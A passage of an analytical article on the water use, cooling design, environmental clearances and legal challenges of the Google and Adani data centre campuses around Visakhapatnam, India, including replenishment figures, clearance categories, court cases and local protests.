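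Air-cooled campuses still consume some freshwater, for which Smith pointed to Google's replenishment pledge. Google aims to replenish 120 per cent of the freshwater it consumes by 2030, "on average, across our offices and data centers", according to a footnote in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026).

Replenishment means paying for projects that save, store or clean water, and counting the estimated volume against the company's own consumption. Google's projects include lining leaky canals, replacing flood irrigation with drip irrigation and dredging silt from lakes. The table shows its progress in billions of litres.

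| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freshwater consumed | 27 | 37 |
| Water replenished | 17 | 29 |
| Share replenished, as reported | 64% | 78% |
| Shortfall | 10 | 8 |

*Converted from US gallons. Figures for 2024 from Axios. Brandt gives the volume and share replenished in 2025, and the freshwater consumed that year follows from them.*

The shortfall shrank in a year when freshwater consumption grew by more than a third, which is real progress. Google expects its 165 existing projects to replenish 19 billion gallons (72 billion litres) a year by 2030, enough to meet its 120 per cent target if consumption is no more than 60 billion litres. Consumption was 37 billion litres in 2025, so it could grow by about 10 per cent a year and Google would still meet the target. At the 2025 growth rate, consumption would pass 60 billion litres in 2027. Google is considering more than 700 further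 project proposals and will probably need many of them.

### Why the company total need not help Vizag

The three campuses' applications ask for 692 thousand litres of freshwater a day. If the campuses consumed all of it:

Yearly consumption = 692,000 × 365 ≈ 253 million litres

Replenishment at 120 per cent = 253 × 1.2 ≈ 303 million litres

Google could provide the 303 million litres near the campuses or anywhere else.

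| Where the projects are | Effect on Vizag's watersheds | Effect elsewhere | Company total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All near Vizag | +50 | 0 | +50 |
| All in other places | −253 | +303 | +50 |

*In millions of litres a year.*

Google would report the same 120 per cent either way. The amount of water is also only about 1 per cent of what the company replenished in 2025, so Google could do nothing in Visakhapatnam and still meet the pledge.

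The usual defence of a company-wide total is that the same money does more good in some places than in others. If a data centre takes water from a wet region and Google pays to save the same amount in the Colorado River basin, the world is probably better off than if Google had spent the money locally. I find this convincing for a site in a wet region, but in Vizag the same reasoning counts against the pledge, because the water comes from a watershed that Google considers under pressure.

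Google counts replenishment by the year, but Visakhapatnam runs short of water in the months before the monsoon. A pond that catches 303 million litres in August does little for a household the following May unless the water soaks into the ground or stays in storage.

Some savings are also temporary. Google's *2026 Water Stewardship Project Portfolio* (2026) describes a lease under which farms on the Colorado River left 10,000 acres unplanted. This kept 50,000 acre-feet (about 62 billion litres) a year in Lake Mead from 2020 to 2022, which is more than Google consumed in all of 2025. But the portfolio lists no saving after 2022, and Smith calls the Vizag project "a multi-decade commitment".

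Google's definition of replenishment is also loose. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* describes it as an effort to "return" water or to improve water quality and ecosystem health. The portfolio includes handwashing stations, a scoping study and support for small sanitation loans, alongside canals and lakes. The first three may be worth more to the people who use them than extra water in a river, but it is hard to see how they would offset water consumption. The portfolio does not give a volume for each project, and Google says it could not independently verify some of the details.

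The pledge covers only water consumed at offices and data centres, not at power stations. If freshwater coal plants supplied the extra electricity for air cooling at Tarluvada and Rambilli, they would consume roughly 2 to 9 MLD of water, depending on the design. That is at least three times the 0.69 MLD that Google would count for all three campuses.

### What Google has planned around the campuses

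Google announced a watershed plan for Visakhapatnam at the groundbreaking in April. Google (2026) named Sponge Collaborative as its partner. The plan combines watershed restoration with reverse osmosis plants, drinking-water kiosks, and support for farming and fishing.

The announcement gives no volume, budget or completion date, and does not name the streams or reservoirs the partners would restore. The kiosks could give people safer water, but they would not add to the supply, because reverse osmosis discards part of the water it treats. Any replenishment would have to come from the restoration work.

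Most of Google's other Indian water projects are far from Visakhapatnam. The portfolio, which runs to the end of 2025, describes lake restoration around Hyderabad, Bengaluru and Pune. For Andhra Pradesh, it lists a programme that helps rural women's groups get loans for water and sanitation. Google's list of newer water initiatives, last updated on 19 November 2026, includes only projects in the United States.

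Replacing the campuses' water locally would not be difficult. The 120 per cent target is 0.83 MLD. The city corporation's figures from around 2021 imply that about 50 MLD disappeared between the sources and people's homes, probably in large part through leaks. Repairs that recovered 2 per cent of this would be enough to meet the target, in dry months as well as wet ones. Google already pays for leak detection at a utility in Omaha, Nebraska.

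The campuses at Tarluvada and Rambilli account for nearly two-thirds of the requested freshwater, but repairs in the city would not help the villages around them. If those campuses draw on the rural water department, as their clearances indicate, Google would need to fund about 0.54 MLD of savings or new supply in the same rural schemes. Smith told AFP that the watershed and the communities around Google's sites "must be better off for our being here". Only local projects can meet that standard, which is stricter than the 120 per cent pledge.

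## What would hold the companies to air cooling

Google chose air cooling using its own method, which it is free to revise. No published account of the permits for the Visakhapatnam campuses mentions a requirement to use air cooling. A legal limit on freshwater use would have nearly the same effect, because cooling towers at the three sites would need about 95 million litres a day and the companies asked for 0.69 million. It is unclear whether the permits set such a limit.

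### How environmental clearance works

India's Environment Impact Assessment Notification of 2006 requires certain large projects to get approval before construction starts. A project's category determines who appraises it and how closely.

| Category | Who decides | Impact assessment report | Public hearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Union environment ministry | Yes | Usually |
| B1 | State authority | Yes | Usually |
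| B2 | State authority | No | No |

The state authority put all three campuses in Category B2, under item 8(a) of the notification's schedule, which covers buildings with 20,000 to 150,000 square metres of built-up area. Item 8(b) covers townships and "area development" projects with at least 150,000 square metres of built-up area or 50 hectares of land. Those projects are in Category B1, so they need an impact assessment report, but they seldom get a public hearing because the notification exempts most item 8 projects from public consultation.

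Data centres have no item of their own in the environmental clearance rules. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior environment minister, told Parliament on 6 August 2026 that they "do not, per se, require Environmental Clearance", according to ThePrint's *AI data centres do not need environment clearance, Centre tells Parliament* (2026). They need it only if their buildings or land are large enough for item 8. A 512 MW data centre therefore goes through the same procedure as a shopping centre with the same floor area, and its cooling method does not affect its category.

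### From application to clearance in nine days

The project companies for Tarluvada and Rambilli applied online on 9 April 2026. The state's expert appraisal committee discussed both proposals the next day at a meeting the companies and their consultant, Pridhvi Envirotech, attended. The State Environment Impact Assessment Authority, which makes the final decision, cleared both on 18 April, ten days before the foundation ceremony. Human Rights Forum compared the two filings and called them "identical, template-based submissions".

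The Adavivaram-Mudasarlova site came later. Human Rights Forum sent the committee its objections on 19 May, and the authority cleared the project on 10 June.

The state was promoting the project while its authority was appraising it. In an order of 17 April, the state's IT department granted several relaxations that Adani Infra had requested. It also promised that the government would "facilitate" any clearances the three sites needed in connection with the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary and a naval submarine base near Rambilli, The News Minute reported. E. A. S. Sarma, a retired civil servant, told the outlet that chief ministers nominate the members of these authorities and that most of the authorities are not very independent. India's Supreme Court has viewed them more favourably, as expert bodies that the central government appoints.

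### What the permits are known to require

The April clearances set few conditions, according to The News Minute. The companies have to follow waste rules, treat their effluent, cover a third of the roof with solar panels and plant trees along the approach roads. None of the reported conditions concerns cooling. Human Rights Forum, which read the clearance orders, the management plans and the committee's minutes, complained that nobody had asked what the sites' true water demand was.

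The clearances may still cap water use. The environment ministry's standard conditions for building projects limit total freshwater use to the amount in the application and require the owner to measure it. State authorities often copy these conditions into their own clearances. If the Andhra Pradesh authority did so, and approved the 246 thousand litres a day requested for Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, cooling towers there would need about 90 times as much water as the clearance allows. The clearance letters would show whether the authority set this limit.

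Under India's water and air pollution laws, the companies also need two consents from the state pollution control board, one for construction and one, renewed periodically, for operation. A spokesman for the ruling Telugu Desam Party (TDP) said this left "no scope for violations", according to The Pioneer. But the board can enforce only the limits it has set. Indian consent orders usually list daily water use by purpose, with a separate line for cooling. A limit of zero there would come close to legally requiring air cooling. Neither the board nor the companies appear to have published the consents for these sites.

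A water supply agreement could also limit how much water the project receives, though so far the public argument has been about a guaranteed minimum. The state's investment terms might be the easiest place to set a cooling requirement, since the government has promised the project subsidies for land, water and electricity and could withhold them if the operator broke the terms. Human Rights Forum has asked the government to publish its memorandum with Google and the partners' commercial arrangements. Until it does, nobody outside the project can tell whether these documents mention cooling.

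Google has publicly committed to air cooling, but Adani Infra's subsidiaries hold the clearances. Counsel for Bolisetty Satyanarayana, who is challenging the project in the Andhra Pradesh High Court, pointed out that Google's name does not appear in the clearances, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra HC seeks clarity on clearances*. A private contract between Google and Adani may well specify the cooling equipment, but residents could not enforce it, and the two companies could amend it without telling anyone.

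### What a switch to evaporation would take

A company might not need a new environmental clearance to add cooling towers later. Clearance letters commonly require the owner to return to the authority before changing what was proposed. But the Adavivaram management plan doesn't describe a cooling system, so the only change from the plan would be the amount of water the towers used.

The pollution board would be harder to avoid, because cooling towers discharge salty wastewater, called blowdown, and the Water Act of 1974 requires the board's consent for a new discharge. At five cycles of concentration, towers for the three sites' full 2,138 MW would discharge about 19 million litres a day, while the applications for Tarluvada and Rambilli list only 0.172 million litres a day of wastewater. The company would also need a much bigger water connection, which the state would have to approve and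 probably build.

Whether a switch would save money depends on the design. The table assumes that Tarluvada and Rambilli run 1,250 MW of computing, that electricity costs 6 rupees a kilowatt-hour and that water costs 100 rupees per thousand litres.

| Existing air-cooled design | Electricity saved by towers | Value a year | Cost of tower water a year | Net saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
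| Chillers remove all the heat | 130 MW | 6.8 billion rupees | 2.0 billion rupees | 4.8 billion rupees |
| Dry coolers remove 80%, chillers 20% | 26 MW | 1.4 billion rupees | 2.0 billion rupees | −0.6 billion rupees |

*Calculated for continuous running, with towers at five cycles of concentration removing only the computers' heat. The prices are round assumptions, and the cost of building the towers is left out.*

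Google would have little financial reason to return to evaporative cooling if it builds the hybrid, but if it uses chillers throughout, it would have that incentive for as long as the buildings last. The design of the water loops inside the buildings may therefore protect the city's water better than a press statement does.

Adding water sprays to dry coolers for the hottest afternoons would be much easier than building cooling towers. It would take pipes, nozzles and a tank, and probably little or no extra floor area. The 20 per cent of freshwater that the Press Trust of India's sources did not account for comes to about 50 million litres a year. If the companies stored this water and sprayed it over 120 hot hours, it could remove about 280 MW of heat by evaporation. They could do this and still report the same yearly water use as in their applications.

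### What meters and reports would show

Owners of cleared projects normally report on their compliance every six months. Under a 2026 clearance on a Government of Assam website, the owner must file such reports, and hiding facts or submitting false data may lead to revocation. In a *Half Yearly Compliance Report* (2025) for a data centre park in Mumbai, the owner gave the capacity in square metres and entered "NA" for the past year's production. A report like that would not reveal a change of cooling system unless one of the clearance conditions covered water.

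Even a rough figure for annual water use would show whether the data centres were using cooling towers. The applications imply just under 0.02 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, while towers running all year would need more than 1.8. Towers are also large and easy to recognise in aerial photographs.

To detect sprays, an inspector would need daily readings from a separate meter on any pipe to the cooling yard. The site's main meter would also help if it showed use rising sharply on hot days when the gardens needed no more water than usual.

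If a government department supplies the water, its bills and the supply agreement are public records, and anyone in India can request them under the Right to Information Act of 2005 without waiting for the companies to release these figures. Officials may refuse on grounds of commercial confidence, but they would find it hard to defend a monthly volume of water as a trade secret.

Voluntary reporting would be a weaker safeguard. Down To Earth reviewed the sustainability reports of six large operators in India, including AdaniConneX and Airtel's Nxtra, and found "a pervasive lack of transparency" about water. Google publishes water use by site elsewhere, so its reports would be more useful here, as long as they include buildings for which Adani holds the permits.

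### No national limit on water or energy use

India has no national data centre policy that limits PUE or WUE. Sudha Murty, a member of the upper house of Parliament, asked the environment ministry in August whether it would create separate clearance rules for data centres, with a way to track their water efficiency. She also asked about guidelines for recycled cooling water and coordination between ministries on groundwater. Singh indicated in reply that the government does not plan a separate framework, according to The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres*.

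Singh pointed to existing rules instead. State authorities consider freshwater availability and a project's water balance, which sets out where its water comes from and where it goes. NDTV's *In Parliament, Centre Lists Water Usage, Environmental Norms For Data Centres* reported that operators who want groundwater have to follow guidelines from 2020, updated in 2023. The national energy-efficiency bureau recommends treated wastewater for cooling towers, but operators do not have to follow this advice.

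The Bureau of Indian Standards has published standards on PUE, WUE and related measures, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres*. Standards of this kind define how to calculate a ratio and leave governments to set any maximum. A WUE limit of 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, as in the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, would rule out full-time cooling towers in Vizag but allow some spraying on hot days.

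In his reply of 6 August, as the press reported it, Singh described how authorities appraise such projects in general. He did not say that anyone had issued a water balance report for Vizag. The TDP's spokesman nevertheless said that Singh had told Parliament that the mandatory water balance report for the clearance "has been issued".

### The distance from the wildlife sanctuary

Opponents' main legal argument is that the central government should have appraised the project. The 2006 notification has a "General Condition" that moves a Category B project to Category A if any part of it lies within a set distance of a protected wildlife area. Opponents cite the original distance of 10 kilometres. A later notification cut this to 5, as the petitioner's lawyer conceded in the Supreme Court of India's *Vanashakti v. Union of India* (2025), but the two sites near the Kambalakonda sanctuary are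 within 5 kilometres of it. In its letter of 19 May, the Human Rights Forum quotes the company's management plan, which puts the Adavivaram-Mudasarlova site 860 metres from the sanctuary and 450 metres from the eco-sensitive zone around it. A later appeal gives 750 and 470 metres. In its clearance for Tarluvada, the authority put the first phase there about 1.53 kilometres from the sanctuary.

Human Rights Forum also accuses the company of making a false declaration. On the application form, the company answered "No" to the questions of whether the General Condition applies and whether the Wildlife (Protection) Act is relevant.

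The company's plan relies on the site being outside the eco-sensitive zone. The state told Reuters that the sanctuary was farther away than the law requires, according to Oman Observer's *Google's $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns*. The state did not say which law it meant, but it most likely based its answer on the zone's boundary. Human Rights Forum replies that the General Condition depends on distance from the sanctuary itself, and the condition's wording supports the group.

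But the General Condition does not apply to item 8. In January 2025 the environment ministry amended the notification to make this explicit, after the National Green Tribunal had ruled in 2024 that the condition did apply. The Supreme Court of India upheld the amendment in the Vanashakti case on 5 August 2025. The judges reasoned that the schedule lists the General Condition beside each item it applies to, such as thermal power plants and cement works, and had never listed it beside items 8(a) and 8(b). In *Confederation of Real Estate Developers Association of India v. Union of India*, builders had appealed to the Supreme Court against the tribunal's ruling. Casemine, a legal research service, says the Vanashakti judgment determines the outcome of those appeals.

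The argument from distance will therefore probably fail as long as the campuses remain under item 8. Neither Human Rights Forum's letter nor Sarma's complaints to the ministry address the judgment. The judgment also makes the company's first "No" defensible, but not obviously the second, because a site less than a kilometre from a sanctuary has some connection with wildlife law.

Sarma's case on Rambilli is weaker still. He cites six forests within about 7 kilometres and an official finding that local groundwater is critically polluted. The General Condition does not cover reserved forests. It counts an area as critically polluted only if the Central Pollution Control Board has notified it as such, and this finding came from the groundwater board.

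### Whether the campuses belong under item 8(a)

Opponents could do better by arguing that item 8(a) is the wrong category. Human Rights Forum says that treating a 512 MW industrial facility as a building keeps its power demand, cooling, diesel fumes and waste heat out of the appraisal. This is a convincing criticism of the system, but the ministry's statement that data centres do go through item 8 counts against it as a legal argument. The Vanashakti judges also struck down an exemption for industrial sheds, so they evidently thought item 8(a) could cover industrial buildings.

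Opponents have a more specific argument based on the size thresholds. Tarluvada and Rambilli each have about 149,000 square metres of built-up area, within 1 per cent of the limit for item 8(a).

| Site | Built-up area (limit 150,000 m²) | Land allotted (limit 50 ha) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarluvada | About 149,000 m² | 108 ha |
| Rambilli | About 149,000 m² | 71 ha |
| Adavivaram-Mudasarlova | 122,859 m² | 67 ha |

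*Built-up areas from The News Minute and Human Rights Forum. Land converted from the acreages listed by Stop Dirty Data Centers.*

All three sites have more than 50 hectares of land, so each could fall under item 8(b) and need an impact assessment report. For Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, the company gave a development footprint of 48.3 hectares, just under the 50-hectare threshold. The companies could argue that they are putting up buildings rather than developing an area, or that the first phase uses only part of the land. If later phases add floor space, Tarluvada and Rambilli would almost certainly cross the separate floor-space threshold.

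Sarma also objects that the authority split one project into pieces. The three sites have about 421,000 square metres of built-up area in total. There is some case for separate clearances, because the sites lie tens of kilometres apart, but separate appraisals leave out their combined demand for water and power.

The backup generators could make the General Condition apply again. Thermal power plants and hazardous chemical stores are separate items in the schedule, and the General Condition applies to both. Human Rights Forum counts 279 MW of diesel generators at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, which would burn 110,000 litres of fuel an hour if they all ran, and calls them a captive power station. Tarluvada and Rambilli would store 2.52 million litres of diesel. A court might not treat emergency generators as a power plant, because they run for only a few hours in most years. But this argument does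 not require overturning the Supreme Court's judgment.

### The High Court petition

Satyanarayana, who leads the water conservation group Jal Biradari, asked the High Court to cancel both the clearance and the allotment of 160 acres of Simhachalam temple land, according to The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026). The state replied that the temple had only leased the land to a state agency, for about 260 million rupees a year. Deccan Chronicle's *High Court Advances Hearing Over Data Centres Near Kambalakonda Sanctuary* (2026) reported that the court brought the hearing forward from 2 September to 24 August after Satyanarayana argued that delay could do irreparable damage.

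On 24 August a bench led by Chief Justice Lisa Gill declined to halt the work. It told the state to ensure that construction proceeded only with all necessary legal and environmental permissions, and to file a single response for all the departments involved, according to The News Minute. *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam* (Verma, 2026), the latest published account, dates from 14 September and covers the court's notice to the other parties, which asks them to answer the petition but does not decide its merits.

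The judges let construction continue while the case is pending, but no reported order contains a finding about environmental damage. The TDP's spokesman was therefore misleading when he said in October that the court had permitted construction because there was no evidence of environmental destruction. The judges' instruction about permissions suggests that they were not yet satisfied that the project had them all.

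Singh's answer in Parliament partly supports Satyanarayana's argument that the clearance covers only the building, since it confirms that clearance depends on the construction project. It also means the company can't have failed to get a separate environmental clearance for operation, because there isn't one. Operation depends on the pollution board's consent, so a cooling requirement in that consent would help residents more than winning the argument about the clearance.

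### The cases at the National Green Tribunal

In his appeal against the June clearance for Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, Boddu Ganga Rao says that the site is just uphill from the Mudasarlova reservoir, that the works could block seven streams feeding it, and that nobody independently studied the catchment. He also challenges a forest officer's permission of 8 May to clear growth from 160 acres, which he says lacked approvals required under forest law. Thyagarajan reported that the tribunal asked the central government to respond and set the next hearing for 26 October. No news outlet appears to have reported an order from that hearing.

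Human Rights Forum's own three cases are about the use of a rural drinking-water scheme. In its May letter, the forum adds that the 246 KLD for Adavivaram-Mudasarlova would also come from such a scheme, so the issue affects all three sites.

The forest dispute extends to Tarluvada. The state authority acknowledged in its clearance that about 90 per cent of the site falls within the Pedda Chukka Konda Reserve Forest, but disregarded this because a Survey of India map shows no forest there. The local forest officer had raised no objection. Sarma argues that a map alone cannot settle whether land legally counts as forest.

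Air cooling answers only a small part of these cases.

| Complaint | What air cooling changes |
| --- | --- |
| Cooling would take too much of the region's water | Answers it, if the companies keep to the plan |
| The sites would draw on rural drinking-water schemes | Removes cooling demand, but the 692 KLD requested remains |
| The authorities did not assess electricity demand | Adds somewhat to the demand |
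| Noise would affect homes and the sanctuary | Makes fan noise more important |
| Building work would block streams or pollute the reservoir | Nothing |
| Diesel generators would pollute the air | Nothing, or slightly more backup power |
| The companies had no right to clear forest or use temple land | Nothing |
| There was no impact report or public hearing | Nothing |

*Complaints from the High Court petition, the tribunal cases and Human Rights Forum's letters.*

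The tribunal could do more to secure air cooling than Google's statements have. It can cancel a clearance or send a project back for a new appraisal, in which the company would have to describe its cooling system. If the authority issuing a new clearance then required dry cooling and set a daily water limit, those conditions would bind the companies that own the sites.

### Protests and the call for a halt

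Human Rights Forum has asked for more than that since April. It wants the authorities to suspend the clearances and stop all work until they have reappraised the project with full impact reports and public hearings. In June the group added that the state should consider no further clearances in the region until it had assessed the combined effects of all existing and proposed projects. Together these demands amount to a moratorium on new data centres around Vizag. The group also wants independent hydrologists to review the Mudasarlova site. Air cooling at Google's sites would not meet the group's demands, since they also concern other developers, power supply and public participation.

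The campaign has grown beyond petitions. Activists and children marched through the city with banners reading "We cannot drink DATA", according to Outlook Business' *Google's $15 bn data centre in Andhra Pradesh faces environmental pushback*. *From US midterms to AP local body polls* (Meenakshi and Singaravel, 2026) reports that two farmers who campaigned against Reliance's planned data centre won seats in Bhogapuram as independents in the local elections of 4 and 5 November. They opposed a different project, but their victories show state politicians that opposition to data centres can win votes.

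The government has mostly treated the critics as opponents to rebut. The IT minister, Nara Lokesh, accused them of spreading deliberate misinformation about water and the environment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deliberate Misinformation on Vizag Data Centres' Environmental, Water Requirements* (2026). Police in Guntur, another city in the state, told the social network X that a Human Rights Forum post against the project broke Indian law. The post included a video alleging environmental violations and a link to a petition, according to The News Minute's *AP govt seeks to restrict HRF social media posts*.

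In April the group asked for community monitoring, with regular public reports of environmental measurements. This is one of its less noticed demands, and meeting it would cost the companies very little. If the reports included daily water readings from each site, residents could check whether the campuses were air-cooled, whatever the permits require.
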